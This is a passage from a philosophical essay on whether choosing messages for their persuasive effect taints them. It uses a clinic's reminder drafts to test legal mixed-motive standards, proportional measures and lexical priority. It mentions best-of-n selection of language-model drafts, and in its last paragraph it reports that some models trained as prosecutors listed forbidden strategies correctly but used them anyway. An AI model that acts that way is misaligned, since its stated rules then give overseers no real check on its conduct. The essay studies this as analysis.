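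### Stricter and more lenient standards

Two of the other standards that Verstein identifies don't depend on what would have happened without the unlawful motive. (The fourth depends on which motive was stronger.) Under an *any-motive standard*, even a small unlawful motive creates liability. US law on health care kickbacks works this way. A company may pay an agent to find tenants for its housing, but not to find patients for treatment that Medicare pays for. If one payment serves both purposes, the whole payment is illegal, even if the company would have made it for the tenants alone.

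Under a *sole-motive standard*, someone is liable only if the unlawful motive was their only one. Congress may not cut off convicts' social security benefits purely to punish them for past crimes, but such a law can be valid if Congress also had even a small budgetary reason. Similarly, in some states, people who build a wall to annoy their neighbours are liable only if they had no other motive.

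If effect counted as the unlawful motive, the three standards would judge the clinic as follows.

| What the clinic did | Any-motive | But-for | Sole-motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened at 80 and sent A, which had 25 bookings | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Screened at 80 and sent D | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Checked nothing and sent F | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Klenk remarks that manipulators are "completely indifferent" to how they reach their goal. This resembles a sole-motive standard, since a sender with any real concern for revealing reasons would not count as manipulative. Such a standard is easy to meet, because a clinic could pass by having its doctor reject only the most useless drafts.

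Each side in a US trial may reject some potential jurors without giving a reason, but not because of their race or sex. Courts have disagreed about which standard to use when a prosecutor had both a racial motive and an acceptable one. According to Verstein, most state courts hold that any bias taints the selection, however little it contributed.

Johnson (2023) recounts in *Flowers for the Arlington Heights Footnote* that eight federal appeals courts applied a but-for test instead. But in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Supreme Court asked only whether race had motivated the prosecutor "in substantial part". Johnson takes this to mean that the but-for test no longer applies to jury selection. She represented Curtis Flowers for almost a decade, so she isn't a neutral observer, but she reports that no lower court had since used the test in its own analysis of whether rejecting a juror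 was lawful. One federal appeals court, reviewing state courts' decisions, had made things even harder for defendants by requiring them to rebut every legitimate reason the prosecutor gave.

Johnson also cites psychology research to argue that courts gain nothing by asking what a prosecutor would have done without the racial motive. A clinic with a written procedure is easier to assess. If the staff wrote down what they would do without the bookings column, anyone can delete it and choose again. A nurse who picked her favourite draft while looking at the bookings figures probably couldn't say which one she would have liked without them.

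### Independent review after a biased start

Many mixed processes have two stages run by different people, such as a marketing team that shortlists drafts and a doctor who checks them. The team might argue that the doctor's honest check removes any objection to the shortlist.

The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was an army reservist whose supervisors at the hospital resented his military duties. They accused him of breaking a workplace rule, and a personnel manager who didn't share their hostility reviewed his file and fired him. The Court held that her review did not automatically protect the hospital. The hospital would not have been liable if her own investigation had led her to fire him for unrelated reasons, but it could be liable if she had relied on the biased accusation.

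Suppose the marketing team shortlists only E and F, the two most effective drafts. The doctor, who knows nothing about the bookings, honestly picks E, but she would have chosen A if she had seen all six. Her review therefore doesn't remove the influence of the bookings.

The same is true when the doctor reads the drafts in order of bookings, starting with the highest, and stops at the first one she approves. D has more bookings than A, so she approves D on its merits and never reads A. Her review would be independent in the sense the Court meant only if she saw the whole pool and were free to choose a draft with fewer bookings.

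### Why effect is not a forbidden motive

In the discrimination cases, the law forbids one of the motives outright. An employer who ignores race still has a business to run and employees to assess, so we can imagine the decision being made without considering race. But a clinic that ignored effect entirely would have no reason to send a reminder, since reminders are meant to get patients to come in. "If effect had not counted" can therefore only mean that it had not counted in choosing between drafts. So the patient's objection is that the clinic let a legitimate aim determine a choice it should not have determined, which is different from an objection to prejudice.

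Some of the law on mixed motives concerns innocent motives. Verstein gives the example of a taxpayer who can't claim a plane ticket as a business expense because she bought it mainly for a holiday, though there was nothing wrong with wanting one. It is also fine for a treatment centre to want patients, but the kickback rule is strict because kickbacks could lead doctors to waste Medicare's money on costlier treatment.

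Someone could defend a strict rule against selecting for effect in the same way, because such selection may favour false drafts that the doctor missed. That argument would be strong for a sender with a hundred drafts and a careless checker, but much weaker for a clinic with six drafts and a good doctor.

A rule against every kind of selection for effect would also forbid a clinic from using a quiz to find its clearest draft. A but-for test doesn't distinguish this clinic from one that chooses its draft by counting bookings, because either clinic might have sent a different draft if it had ignored its results.

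## Proportional views: measuring how much effect decided

Under a but-for test, a clinic that sets its pass mark at 90 and sends B gets the same verdict as one that sets it at 65 and sends E. Yet the second clinic seems to let bookings decide far more. On a *proportional view*, that difference matters because taint grows with how much effect influenced the choice. A clinic that uses bookings only to break ties loses very little legitimacy, while one that checks nothing and sends F loses a great deal.

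A proportional view fits Klenk's remark that the wrongness of manipulation can be a matter of degree. It would also give some meaning to Gorin's phrase about choosing a method "disproportionately" for its usefulness. But anyone who accepts the view needs a way to work out how much a message's expected effect influenced the decision to choose it.

### Which motive was stronger

The law has a threshold version of the proportional view. Under what Verstein calls the *primary-motive standard*, someone is liable only if the unlawful motive was stronger than the lawful one. He describes how US courts applied it to electoral maps. A legislature that redrew districts partly to limit a racial minority's influence could still win if it cared more about a lawful aim, such as protecting sitting members from challengers. Courts also use the standard to decide whether a payment is a tax-free gift. It can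 be one if the giver acted mainly from generosity, even if self-interest was also a motive.

On Verstein's scale, where a motive of strength 1 is just enough to act on alone, this standard makes someone liable when the unlawful motive b is stronger than the lawful motive a. That reverses the but-for verdicts on the two invented employers. The slightly prejudiced one (a = 0.9, b = 0.2) is no longer liable, and the extremely prejudiced one (a = 1.1, b = 3.0) now is. Both changes seem like improvements.

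However, suppose the extremely prejudiced employer had a lawful motive of strength 3.1. He would no longer be liable, although he would be just as prejudiced. Any view based on a motive's *share* has this feature, because strengthening the other motive reduces that share.

The verdict can also depend on how one groups the motives, as Verstein notes. Suppose a clinic sends a reminder because it is true, because it will help patients and because it will bring in money, and each motive has a strength of 0.4. Their combined strength of 1.2 is enough for the clinic to act, but the 0.8 from any two would not be. If helping patients and bringing in money both count as concern for effect, effect is the primary motive, at 0.8 to 0.4 for accuracy. If all three motives count separately, the clinic has no primary motive.

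### What the numbers mean

The legal scholar Martin Katz objected that Verstein had not adequately justified putting numbers on motives. He also thought Verstein's new labels might confuse readers who already had causal terms such as "necessary" and "sufficient".

Verstein (2018), in *Who Cares About the Cult of Ptolemy?*, replies that readers can treat the numbers as a "tractable metaphor". The numbers mark positions on a diagram that shows which combinations of motives the law distinguishes, and using them doesn't require believing that motives come in exact amounts. Verstein also points out that Katz ends up accepting the numbers. In a 2018 review for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend recent scholarship, Katz had explained that numbers can represent one cause as stronger than another, which his own earlier scheme of necessary and sufficient causes couldn't do.

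The metaphor of motives as amounts is good enough for mapping legal rules, but a proportional view needs the amounts to be real if one message is to count as twice as tainted as another. If a dismissal requires motives that add up to 1, seeing an employer dismiss someone shows that his motives came to at least 1, but not whether they came to 1.1 or 4.1.

Verstein's model also fits the clinic poorly. It adds motives together, but under a screen, bookings can't make up for a failing accuracy mark, and accuracy above the pass mark counts for nothing. One mark of accuracy therefore isn't worth any fixed number of bookings, which makes it hard to say which motive weighed more.

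### Counting how far each step narrows the choice

A defender of the proportional view could instead measure how much work each step does. The clinic starts with six drafts and ends with one. Cutting a pool in half is one *bit* of selection, and in general a step contributes

bits = log₂ (drafts before ÷ drafts after)

Screening for accuracy reduces six drafts to four, which is 0.58 bits of selection. Ranking by effect then reduces four to one, which is 2 bits. By this measure, ranking by effect accounts for 77 per cent of the selection.

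But suppose the staff add ten plainly false drafts to the pool. The doctor rejects them all, and the clinic sends D as before. The screen now cuts 16 drafts to four, which is 2 bits, so effect's share falls to 50 per cent. An eleventh false draft would bring it just below half, and the clinic would then meet a primary-motive standard just by adding false drafts to the pool.

The share also depends on whether the clinic screens or ranks first, even though both orders always lead to the same message. If the clinic ranks first, the doctor reads F, E and D and never sees the other three. One could say that the ranking cut six drafts to three, which is 1 bit, and the doctor cut three to one, which is 1.58 bits. Effect's share is then 39 per cent instead of 77. But the clinic stopped at three only because the doctor approved D, so the ranking's contribution can't be separated from the screen's.

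### Ignoring what the screen did

Adding false drafts doesn't change the measure if we count only the bits that ranking by effect contributes. Four drafts pass the accuracy check whether the pool has six or sixteen, so effect contributes 2 bits either way.

Adding near-copies of a draft to the pool does affect this number. Suppose a writer makes twelve copies of A, each with a comma moved or a greeting changed, and all of them pass and bring in about 10 bookings each. The ranking now narrows 16 drafts to one, so its contribution doubles to 4 bits. The clinic still sends D, and it is hard to believe that adding copies of A has made D twice as manipulative.

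A refined version of this measure applies to *best-of-n* selection, in which a language model or some other source produces n drafts and the sender keeps the one with the highest score. If the drafts are independent and never tie, the amount of selection is

log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. This measures how far the messages that go out differ, on average, from those the source would produce without any selection. The subtraction allows for the fact that the best of n drafts is usually not the best that the source could ever produce. The formula gives 0.64 for four drafts and 1.84 for sixteen. It has the same weakness as a plain count, because n is the only thing that goes into it. Near-copies aren't independent drafts, but someone has to notice that before using the formula.

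The number of drafts is also a poor measure of how much influence the selection had. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, ranking replies increased persuasiveness much more for the open models than for the commercial ones.

The clinic could treat near-copies as one draft, but then it would need a rule for how similar two drafts must be to count as one. The but-for test had the same problem in deciding what counts as the same message.

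### Measuring the accuracy given up

Patients might well care that the clinic sent D, which scored 81 for accuracy, when A scored 96. They probably don't care how many times the clinic halved its pool. The clinic gave up 15 marks of accuracy for bookings, and adding false drafts or near-copies of A to the pool doesn't change that figure.

A sender can lower this figure by never writing A. The most accurate draft would then be B, with 90, and the clinic would appear to give up only 9 marks of accuracy. If the clinic didn't write B either, the figure would be 5, and if it wrote only D, the figure would be 0.

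In the table, the clinic sends D from every pool.

| Pool | Effect's share of the bits | Bits contributed by effect | Accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original six drafts | 77% | 2 | 15 |
| Ten plainly false drafts added | 50% | 2 | 15 |
| Twelve near-copies of A added | 96% | 4 | 15 |
| A never written | 68% | 1.6 | 9 |

The amount given up also depends on what the clinic would have done instead of ranking by bookings. The drafts that passed had an average score of about 88, so if the clinic would have picked one of them at random, patients lost only 7 marks on average because of the ranking. If A had brought in 25 bookings, the clinic would have given up nothing. Like a but-for test, then, the amount given up is more useful for judging what patients lost than how the clinic behaved.

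### Causes that work together

More careful measurement may not solve the problem. In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), the biologist Richard Lewontin criticised attempts to divide a person's traits into a part due to genes and a part due to environment. He gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks, but if one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each built. Sober's *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988) takes up the problem of dividing responsibility among causes.

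The clinic's two steps are more like mixing mortar and laying bricks than like two men laying bricks. Suppose a health authority tries four procedures in four similar towns and counts the patients who end up correctly informed about screening. (The figures are invented.)

| Procedure | Thousands of patients correctly informed |
|---|---|
| Neither step | 0 |
| Accuracy screen alone | 4 |
| Ranking by effect alone | 1 |
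| Both | 9 |

The screen alone produces an accurate reminder that many patients ignore, while the ranking alone produces one that patients pay attention to but that is often wrong. Using both steps informs 9,000 people, 4,000 more than the separate results added together.

Removing the ranking would lose 5,000 of the 9,000, and removing the screen would lose 8,000. These losses add up to 13,000, which is more than the total. To say how many of the 9,000 are due to the ranking, someone has to decide how to divide credit for the extra 4,000 between the ranking and the screen.

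| Treatment of the extra 4,000 | Screen | Ranking | Ranking's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All credited to the screen | 8,000 | 1,000 | 11% |
| Divided in proportion to what each step does alone | 7,200 | 1,800 | 20% |
| Divided equally | 6,000 | 3,000 | 33% |
| All credited to the ranking | 4,000 | 5,000 | 56% |

The equal division comes from a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Each step's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order of the steps. The screen adds 4,000 if it comes first and 8,000 if it comes second, for an average of 6,000. The ranking adds 1,000 if it comes first and 5,000 if it comes second, for an average of 3,000. The same rule would average the clinic's two figures for effect, 2 bits and 1 bit, to 1.5 bits, or 58 per cent of the total.

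Neither the ranking nor the screen produces any of the extra 4,000 without the other, so it seems arbitrary to favour one. This gives some support to equal division, but it shows only that the steps are alike in this respect. It doesn't show that 2,000 patients owe their knowledge to the ranking and another 2,000 to the screen, since all 4,000 needed both. The choice of rule matters for a threshold at one half, because the ranking's share can fall on either side of it depending on the rule.

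The example also casts doubt on the view that a larger share makes a message more manipulative. Here the share measures the ranking's contribution to something good. If the ranking helped inform even more people, its share would rise, but it would be strange to conclude that the reminder had become more manipulative.

### A defence from degrees of causation

Courts and ordinary people often divide responsibility among joint causes, and some philosophers think there is a principled way to do it. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees 2009) starts with three walkers who lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger. No walker passes a but-for test, because any two of them could have lifted the tree, yet it would be absurd to say that nobody helped.

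Braham and van Hees therefore count an action as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actions that actually took place and would together have been enough for the outcome. An action is either necessary to a given set or not, but it can be necessary to more sets than another action is, which makes its overall contribution larger. They calculate each action's share by dividing the number of sets it is necessary to by the sum of those numbers for all actions.

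For example, suppose one litre of a toxin is enough to kill the fish in a river, and one firm pours in two litres while another pours in half a litre. If we treat each half-litre as a separate action, any two of the five are enough to kill the fish, so all five contribute equally. The first firm therefore made four-fifths of the total contribution and the second made one-fifth.

That seems a reasonable answer, but the shares depend on which sets we count. In another example, a committee approves a proposal if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favour. If we count only sets with no unnecessary members, member 1 belongs to just one and gets a share of 1/13, while each of the others gets 3/13. Braham and van Hees reject this result because member 1 could have passed the proposal alone. If we also count sets that include unnecessary members, provided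 that at least one member is necessary, member 1 gets 11/23 and each of the others gets 3/23.

For the clinic, their preferred measure assigns half to the screen and half to the ranking, because D goes out only if both steps take place. The result is the same whether the pass mark is 65 or 90, so the measure can't show that the clinic with the lower mark relied more on effect.

The shares change if we divide the clinic's procedure differently. Suppose one check rejects F for exaggeration and another rejects E for a false deadline. The clinic needs both checks and the ranking to select D, so effect's share falls to a third. We could instead divide the procedure into five comparisons. D beats A, B and C on bookings and E and F on accuracy, so effect's share becomes 60 per cent.

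Braham and van Hees know that such divisions matter. In one of their examples, three firms each dump enough toxin to kill the fish, and each has a third of the total. If one firm buys another and dumps both toxins, counting firms would give the remaining two half each. Braham and van Hees instead count acts of dumping, so the merged firm has two-thirds. They assume that each case has one appropriate division into actions. This is plausible for toxins in a river, but nothing about the clinic makes three steps more appropriate than two or five.

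Braham and van Hees don't use Shapley's rule, partly because they doubt its assumption of additivity. In the screening example, additivity lets us split the result into three simpler cases (4,000 patients from the screen, 1,000 from the ranking and 4,000 who need both), divide up each one and add the answers. They argue that combining two situations can create a new pattern of causes, whose shares needn't follow from those in the old patterns.

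They also say that causal shares alone don't determine responsibility. In their example, a junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner while a senior officer, whose orders would have prevailed, stands by in silence. The two have equal causal shares, but the senior officer is more responsible.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, discuss another defence, by the philosopher Alex Kaiserman, of the view that joint causes can contribute to different degrees. He compares them to several people surrounding a tree. It makes no sense to say that one person surrounded it more than another, but one may have contributed more to surrounding it. Kaiserman accepts that there are several ways to measure contribution, and that one is better than another only for a particular use.

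Baron and colleagues reject degrees of causation. They imagine that one of them had the guiding idea but did almost no work, another spent the most hours on routine tasks, and a third wrote most of the words. They argue that each fact matters for some purpose, such as deciding whom to thank or who should do the revisions, but that asking who did more of the *causing* adds nothing. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the opposite view and points out how much everyday talk relies on a graded notion, as when people ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. Baron and colleagues can answer that such a question is often about how much pollution each factory caused, which is easier to measure.

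They also argue that no overall score could combine the different measures. They borrow a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. Applied to causes, it says that no method of turning several rankings into one complete ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

- It works whatever the separate rankings are.
- If every ranking puts one cause above another, the combined ranking does too.
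- The order of two causes depends only on how those two compare, not on where either stands relative to some other cause.
- No single ranking always decides the result.

Someone could drop one of the conditions, but Baron and colleagues think it more natural to accept that some causes can't be ranked against each other. For the clinic, that would mean no longer looking for a single measure of how much of the choice was due to effect, and instead asking directly about things like how much accuracy was given up.

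### A pool that the sender doesn't control

Several of the problems arose because the clinic decides which drafts to write. A defender of the proportional view could instead define the pool as the drafts a conscientious communicator would have considered. Such a communicator wouldn't write ten plainly false reminders or count a moved comma as a new draft. She would certainly think of a plain description of the test, so a clinic that never wrote A would still have to explain why it didn't send something like it.

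This works quite well for the accuracy given up. A clinic that wrote only D would give up 15 marks, just like the clinic that wrote A and rejected it. Courts similarly judge a driver by what a reasonable person would have done, and people manage to apply that standard without an exact definition.

It works badly for effect's share, though. A conscientious communicator might not have considered E and F, since both fail the accuracy check. The pool would then be A, B, C and D, the screen would remove nothing, and effect would account for 100 per cent of the selection. Effect's share therefore grows as the imaginary communicator takes more care about truth when she writes.

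Even for accuracy, the proposal assumes we already know roughly what information patients are owed. Two conscientious people might disagree about whether a short reminder should mention false alarms, and the clinic's score would depend on which of them we asked. The score can still be useful, but it can't settle arguments about what the clinic should have said.

### Comparing similar processes

The measures are most useful when two processes differ in only one way. Suppose three clinics use the original six drafts and the same doctor, and always screen first, but have different pass marks.

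| Pass mark | Draft sent | Effect's share of the bits | Bits contributed by effect | Accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | B | 39% | 1 | 6 |
| 80 | D | 77% | 2 | 15 |
| 65 | E | 90% | 2.3 | 26 |

All three measures put the clinics in the same order. Unlike a but-for test, a proportional view can therefore show that effect played a larger part at the clinic with the lower pass mark. But the message from the clinic with a pass mark of 80 isn't necessarily twice as tainted as the one from the clinic with a pass mark of 90, even though its figure of 77 is about twice the other's 39.

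Such comparisons can also guide a sender who wants to reduce taint. If the pool and the checker stay the same, raising the pass mark never increases the number of drafts left to choose from on the basis of effect, or the accuracy given up by choosing that way. A clinic can therefore know that a change is an improvement without knowing how tainted its messages were before.

The measures can disagree when processes differ in more ways. One clinic might test 64 wordings of A, all within one mark of each other for accuracy, and send the one that gets the most bookings. Effect then contributes 6 bits, but the clinic gives up at most one mark of accuracy. If another clinic writes only A and D and sends D, effect contributes one bit, but the clinic gives up 15 marks. A patient who wanted the most accurate reminder available has a much stronger complaint against the second clinic, though one who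 dislikes having wording tuned until she responds to it may be more troubled by the first clinic's 64 trials.

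## Lexical priority: accuracy first, effect only afterwards

Under lexical priority, effect may count only once the message fully satisfies the demands of accuracy. We therefore need to know which aim gives way to the other, but not how much each contributed to the choice.

### Which motive is the condition

Kant, in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), argues that everyone acts on two incentives, respect for the moral law and self-love, either of which would be sufficient on its own. Since everyone has both, whether a person is good or bad depends on "which of the two incentives he makes the condition of the other". A good person pursues her own happiness only if morality permits it, while a bad person does what morality requires only if it doesn't reduce his happiness too much.

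According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant*, a bad person can accept morality's requirements so long as they suit his inclinations. Kant even allows that such a person may behave impeccably, since telling the truth spares people the worry of keeping their lies consistent.

On this approach, what matters is whether the clinic seeks bookings on condition that its reminders are accurate, or keeps them accurate on condition that it doesn't lose too many bookings. Having mixed motives doesn't matter. Wanting patients to have a useful test is benevolence rather than self-love, but Kant ranks both below the moral law. In a note to his preface, he writes that we must weigh an act against the moral law before we direct it to the happiness of others.

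Kant's view also doesn't allow for degrees. In a later footnote in Jonathan Bennett's version of *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*, Kant approves of the Christian picture of good and evil as heaven and hell rather than heaven and earth, because good and evil do not shade into each other. This gives lexical priority one advantage over proportional views. Adding ten false drafts to the pool changes effect's share of the selection, but it doesn't change which aim the clinic puts first.

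But Kant calls a person who puts his motives in the wrong order evil, despite all his good deeds. Few people would say that of a clinic that sends true reminders mainly to fill its appointments, and one can use Kant's test without accepting his harsh verdict.

### Requirements, exclusions and constraints

The word "lexical" comes from John Rawls, who shortened it from "lexicographical". A dictionary sorts words by their first letter, and by their second only when the first letters match. Rawls ranked principles of justice in the same way, so that a society must satisfy the principle of equal liberty before it turns to inequalities of wealth. He saw that this works only if the earlier principles set definite requirements that people can fulfil. If the first principle were to produce as much happiness as possible, a society would never finish satisfying it, and no later principle would apply.

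The legal philosopher Joseph Raz helps explain what priority demands of someone making a decision. Heuer (2023) explains in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* that Raz thinks some obligations combine an ordinary reason to do something with an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act for reasons of a certain kind. In one of Raz's examples, Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests when choosing a school. Private school fees would prevent Colin from writing a book, which is a good reason to prefer a state school, but because of his promise he shouldn't act on it. Similarly, bookings are a good reason to send a reminder, but they aren't a reason for the clinic's doctor to pass a draft.

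Robert Nozick distinguished goals from *side constraints*. Course notes from Pomona College illustrate the difference with a sheriff who could do more good overall by violating an innocent person's rights. If rights were goals, the sheriff would have to weigh the results of respecting them against the results of violating them. As side constraints, they limit what he may do, whatever the results. Even a sheriff whose only goal was to prevent rights violations might violate one person's rights to protect several others'. Nozick called the view that rights are goals of this kind a "utilitarianism of rights", according to a reading guide from the University at Buffalo.

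Making accuracy the aim is not always stricter than making it a limit, and the distinction matters even for a clinic that cares only about truth. Suppose a rumour has convinced patients that the test finds just 10 per cent of cancers, when it really finds 90 per cent, and that readers settle halfway between the rumour and the figure in the reminder. A true reminder would leave them believing 50 per cent. A false one claiming 100 per cent would leave them at 55, which is closer to the truth. A clinic whose goal was accurate belief would therefore send the false reminder, while one that treated truthfulness as a side constraint would not.

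### Two clinics that both claim to put accuracy first

Two clinics with the same six drafts could both say that they put accuracy first. One looks for the most bookings among drafts that score at least 80 for accuracy, so it sends D. The other looks for the most accurate draft and uses bookings only to break ties, so it sends A.

In ordinary speech, the clinic that sends A has the better claim to be putting accuracy first. If a clinic told a patient that it put accuracy first, she would be surprised to learn that it had chosen a reminder scoring 81 over one scoring 96.

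But the clinic that sends D fits the philosophers' accounts at least as well. Its pass mark is the kind of definite requirement that Rawls thought had to come first. The mark is also a side constraint, and the clinic seeks bookings only on condition that a draft passes, which is the order Kant approves of. Both clinics use a lexical order, but the one that sends D grades accuracy only as pass or fail, so A, B, C and D tie and bookings decide between them, while the other uses the full scale of 100.

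Accuracy is also an odd aim for a reminder, because a clinic that cared about nothing else could avoid every inaccuracy by sending nothing. Both clinics send reminders because they want patients to book. They differ only in whether they let that goal settle the choice between acceptable drafts.

So the clinic that sends D can fairly say that accuracy is its first requirement, but "accuracy first" is a misleading slogan if patients will take it to mean that the clinic sends the most accurate reminder it has.

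Whether the clinic's policy is enough to make the message legitimate depends partly on what its accuracy limit requires. A con artist who never says anything literally false also treats accuracy as a limit. If the doctor requires each draft to help patients see their reasons as well, the clinic no longer looks indifferent in Klenk's sense.

A patient might still complain that she got D when A was available. The clinic could reply that it owes her an adequate message, not the best one. A surgeon who explains an operation adequately doesn't wrong her patient just because a better explanation exists. But the patient might feel wronged if the surgeon had the better explanation ready and dropped it because too many people refused the operation after hearing it.

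That is close to what the clinic did with A. The clinic's reply succeeds only if the 15 marks between A and D contain nothing that patients are owed, such as information they would reasonably want before deciding. Otherwise the pass mark was too low. Treating accuracy as a limit is sufficient only if the limit is high enough to require that information.

The clinic's reason for the limit may also matter. Nozick opened his lecture *How To Do Things with Principles* by asking whether principles constrain self-interest or advance it. A clinic might keep its accuracy check only because a scandal would reduce bookings. The check would then limit bookings from one campaign to protect bookings from later ones. Kant describes a similar case, a liar who becomes honest to protect his reputation.

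Kant distinguishes three ways of falling short, which correspond to three kinds of clinic:

- **Frailty.** The clinic means to keep its rule but waives it in a bad month.
- **Impurity.** The clinic keeps the rule, but respect for the truth wouldn't be enough without the fear of scandal.
- **Perversity.** The clinic keeps the rule only while doing so costs few bookings.

The frail and perverse clinics will sooner or later send their patients a false reminder, but the impure clinic may never send one, as long as scandals remain likely. Kant would still say that its honesty lacks moral worth, like that of a shopkeeper who is honest for profit, but that doesn't show that either of them wrongs anyone.

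### When ties almost never happen

The clinic that uses bookings only to break ties has a different problem. Suppose it has six drafts, each equally likely to receive any mark on the doctor's scale. The table shows how often two or more drafts would tie for most accurate.

| Number of possible marks | Chance of a tie at the top |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a doctor scores messages for accuracy on a fine scale, the messages rarely tie, so effect almost never decides between them and "accuracy first, effect afterwards" becomes "accuracy only". Rawls expected this of a first principle that can never be fully satisfied. A doctor who scores accuracy out of 1,000 will let effect decide less often than one who scores it out of 10, but doesn't necessarily care more about truth.

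Strict priority also forbids some sensible trade-offs. Suppose the test finds 897 of every 1,000 cancers. One draft gives that figure and another says "about nine in ten". Out of 100 trial readers, 40 can say how good the test is after reading the exact version, compared with 85 after reading the rounded one. Almost anyone would send the rounded version. But if the doctor gives the exact figure one more mark for accuracy, strict priority requires the clinic to send it, however few people take it in.

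Rawls faces a similar objection. *On the Lexical Ordering of Social States According To Rawls' Principles* (1992) points out that his second principle seems to forbid even a tiny loss to the least prosperous, however large the gain to people who are better off. Rawls conceded that a lexical order seems to offend our sense of moderation. He thought it couldn't be strictly correct in general but might be a useful approximation in special conditions.

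A defender of strict priority could answer that the doctor should mark drafts by what readers believe afterwards. The rounded version would then be the more accurate of the two, and strict priority would favour it. This is a good reply when the gain is in understanding, but not when it is something else. If a draft that was one mark less accurate led to ten more early diagnoses, strict priority would still rule it out, because early diagnoses are not a form of accuracy.

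Raz's account allows a more moderate priority. Heuer notes that obligations, like other reasons, can be defeated. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may break the promise if an elderly relative urgently needs help. A clinic could likewise exclude bookings as a reason for sending a less accurate draft, but still let its staff send a quick, rough warning about a contaminated medicine. The philosopher Noam Gur thinks it unreasonable to exclude valid reasons completely. But if the priority has exceptions, someone must decide how serious a case has to be to qualify, which brings back some of the weighing that the lexical order was meant to avoid.

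### Treating close marks as ties

A simpler way to soften strict priority is to ignore small differences. The doctor probably can't tell a draft that deserves 96 from one that deserves 95, so it seems pointless to let one mark decide between them. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer chooses the one with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer treats them as equally intelligent and chooses the one with more experience.

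The clinic could adopt the same rule with a tolerance of 6 marks. It would compare drafts in pairs, choosing the more accurate one if their accuracy differs by more than 6 marks and the more effective one otherwise.

| Drafts compared | Difference in accuracy | Deciding factor | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | Bookings | B |
| B and C | 4 | Bookings | C |
| A and C | 10 | Accuracy | A |

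B beats A and C beats B, but A beats C, so the rule gives no best draft of the three.

Tversky observes that the winner under such a rule can depend on the order of the comparisons. If the clinic compares A with B and then the winner with C, it sends C. If it starts with B and C, it sends A, and if it starts with A and C, it sends B. With all six drafts, the clinic sends D if it starts with the most accurate and works down, and B if it starts with the least accurate and works up.

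His example of a car buyer shows how a seller could exploit this. The buyer plans to spend $2,089 on a basic model. The salesman offers power steering for $78 more, then a radio for $47, then power brakes for $64, and each time the difference seems negligible. The final price is $2,593, and the buyer realises he would never have agreed to pay $504 for all the extras together.

A clinic that compares each new draft with the winner of its last campaign could lose accuracy in the same way. If each new draft is 6 marks less accurate than the current reminder and slightly more effective, accuracy falls from 96 to 60 over six campaigns, even though the clinic would never have chosen the 60-mark reminder over the 96-mark one in a direct comparison.

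Tversky didn't conclude that such rules are irrational. They save effort and may approximate what people really want very well, as long as "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods". That condition may hold for an employer with a pile of applications, but is less likely to hold for a clinic whose writers know the tolerance and get credit for bookings.

It is unclear how often people choose like this. Tversky selected eight of 18 students because their choices between simple gambles in a first session suggested the pattern, and he found statistically significant cycles in five of the eight. Ranyard and Taylor report in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported him but later research cast doubt on the evidence. Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the cycles predicted by one rule of this kind. The clinic still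 faces a cycle however people usually choose, because the cycle follows from the rule and the marks.

The clinic could avoid the cycle by measuring every draft against the most accurate one in the pool. It would keep A and B, the drafts within 6 marks of the top score, and send B, the more effective of the two. But if nobody had written A, B would be the most accurate draft, C would be within 6 marks of it, and the clinic would send C. Writers who wanted more bookings could therefore get them by not writing the most accurate draft. A fixed-length shortlist has the same fault.

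A fixed pass mark has neither problem. Each draft passes or fails on its own score, and those that pass are ranked in a single order by bookings. But the clinic then treats scores of 80 and 96 as equally good, yet fails a 79, which the doctor can't reliably tell from an 80. It rejects a draft that scores 79 however many early diagnoses it would bring, so the objection about trivial losses still applies at the boundary. The choice of 80 also needs a justification.

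### What the sender would do in a conflict

A defender of lexical priority could say that the scales don't matter, because priority depends on what the sender would do if accuracy and effect conflicted. A clinic that would always give up bookings for accuracy has its aims in the right order even if no two drafts ever tie on accuracy, just as someone can put her children before her career without ever having to choose between them.

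This answers the worry about ties, but we still need a standard of accuracy. The clinic that sends D gives up bookings to avoid sending F, which fails the check, but gives up accuracy to send D instead of A. We have to say whether the conflict is with what accuracy requires or with being as accurate as possible before we can ask which aim gives way.

The reply is also hard to apply to a sender who has never faced a conflict between accuracy and effect. Suppose a clinic's most effective draft of each reminder has always been its most accurate. Its record is perfect, but a clinic that cared only about bookings would have sent the same reminders. Kant warns that people with a clear conscience rarely ask whether they merely had the luck to escape temptation.

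One could test the clinic by slipping false but popular drafts into its pool and seeing whether it sends them. A clinic that sends the false draft in one conflict out of ten would still have a 35 per cent chance of passing ten such tests, and it would take 29 to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The size of the temptation matters too, since a clinic that gives up 11 bookings per 100 patients to stay accurate might not give up 60. Kant quotes a British member of parliament who said that "every man has his price". Under strict priority, no number of extra bookings would lead the clinic to send a false message, but a clinic that has always refused may not yet have been offered enough of them.

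A stated policy is only weak evidence. Some of the models that Wei and colleagues trained as prosecutors could correctly list the forbidden strategies but used them anyway. And if a clinic has no policy and its staff have never considered what to do when accuracy and effect conflict, there may be no fact about what it would do. It would be unfair to call such a clinic manipulative over a conflict that never happened, but the clinic can't claim to put accuracy first either.

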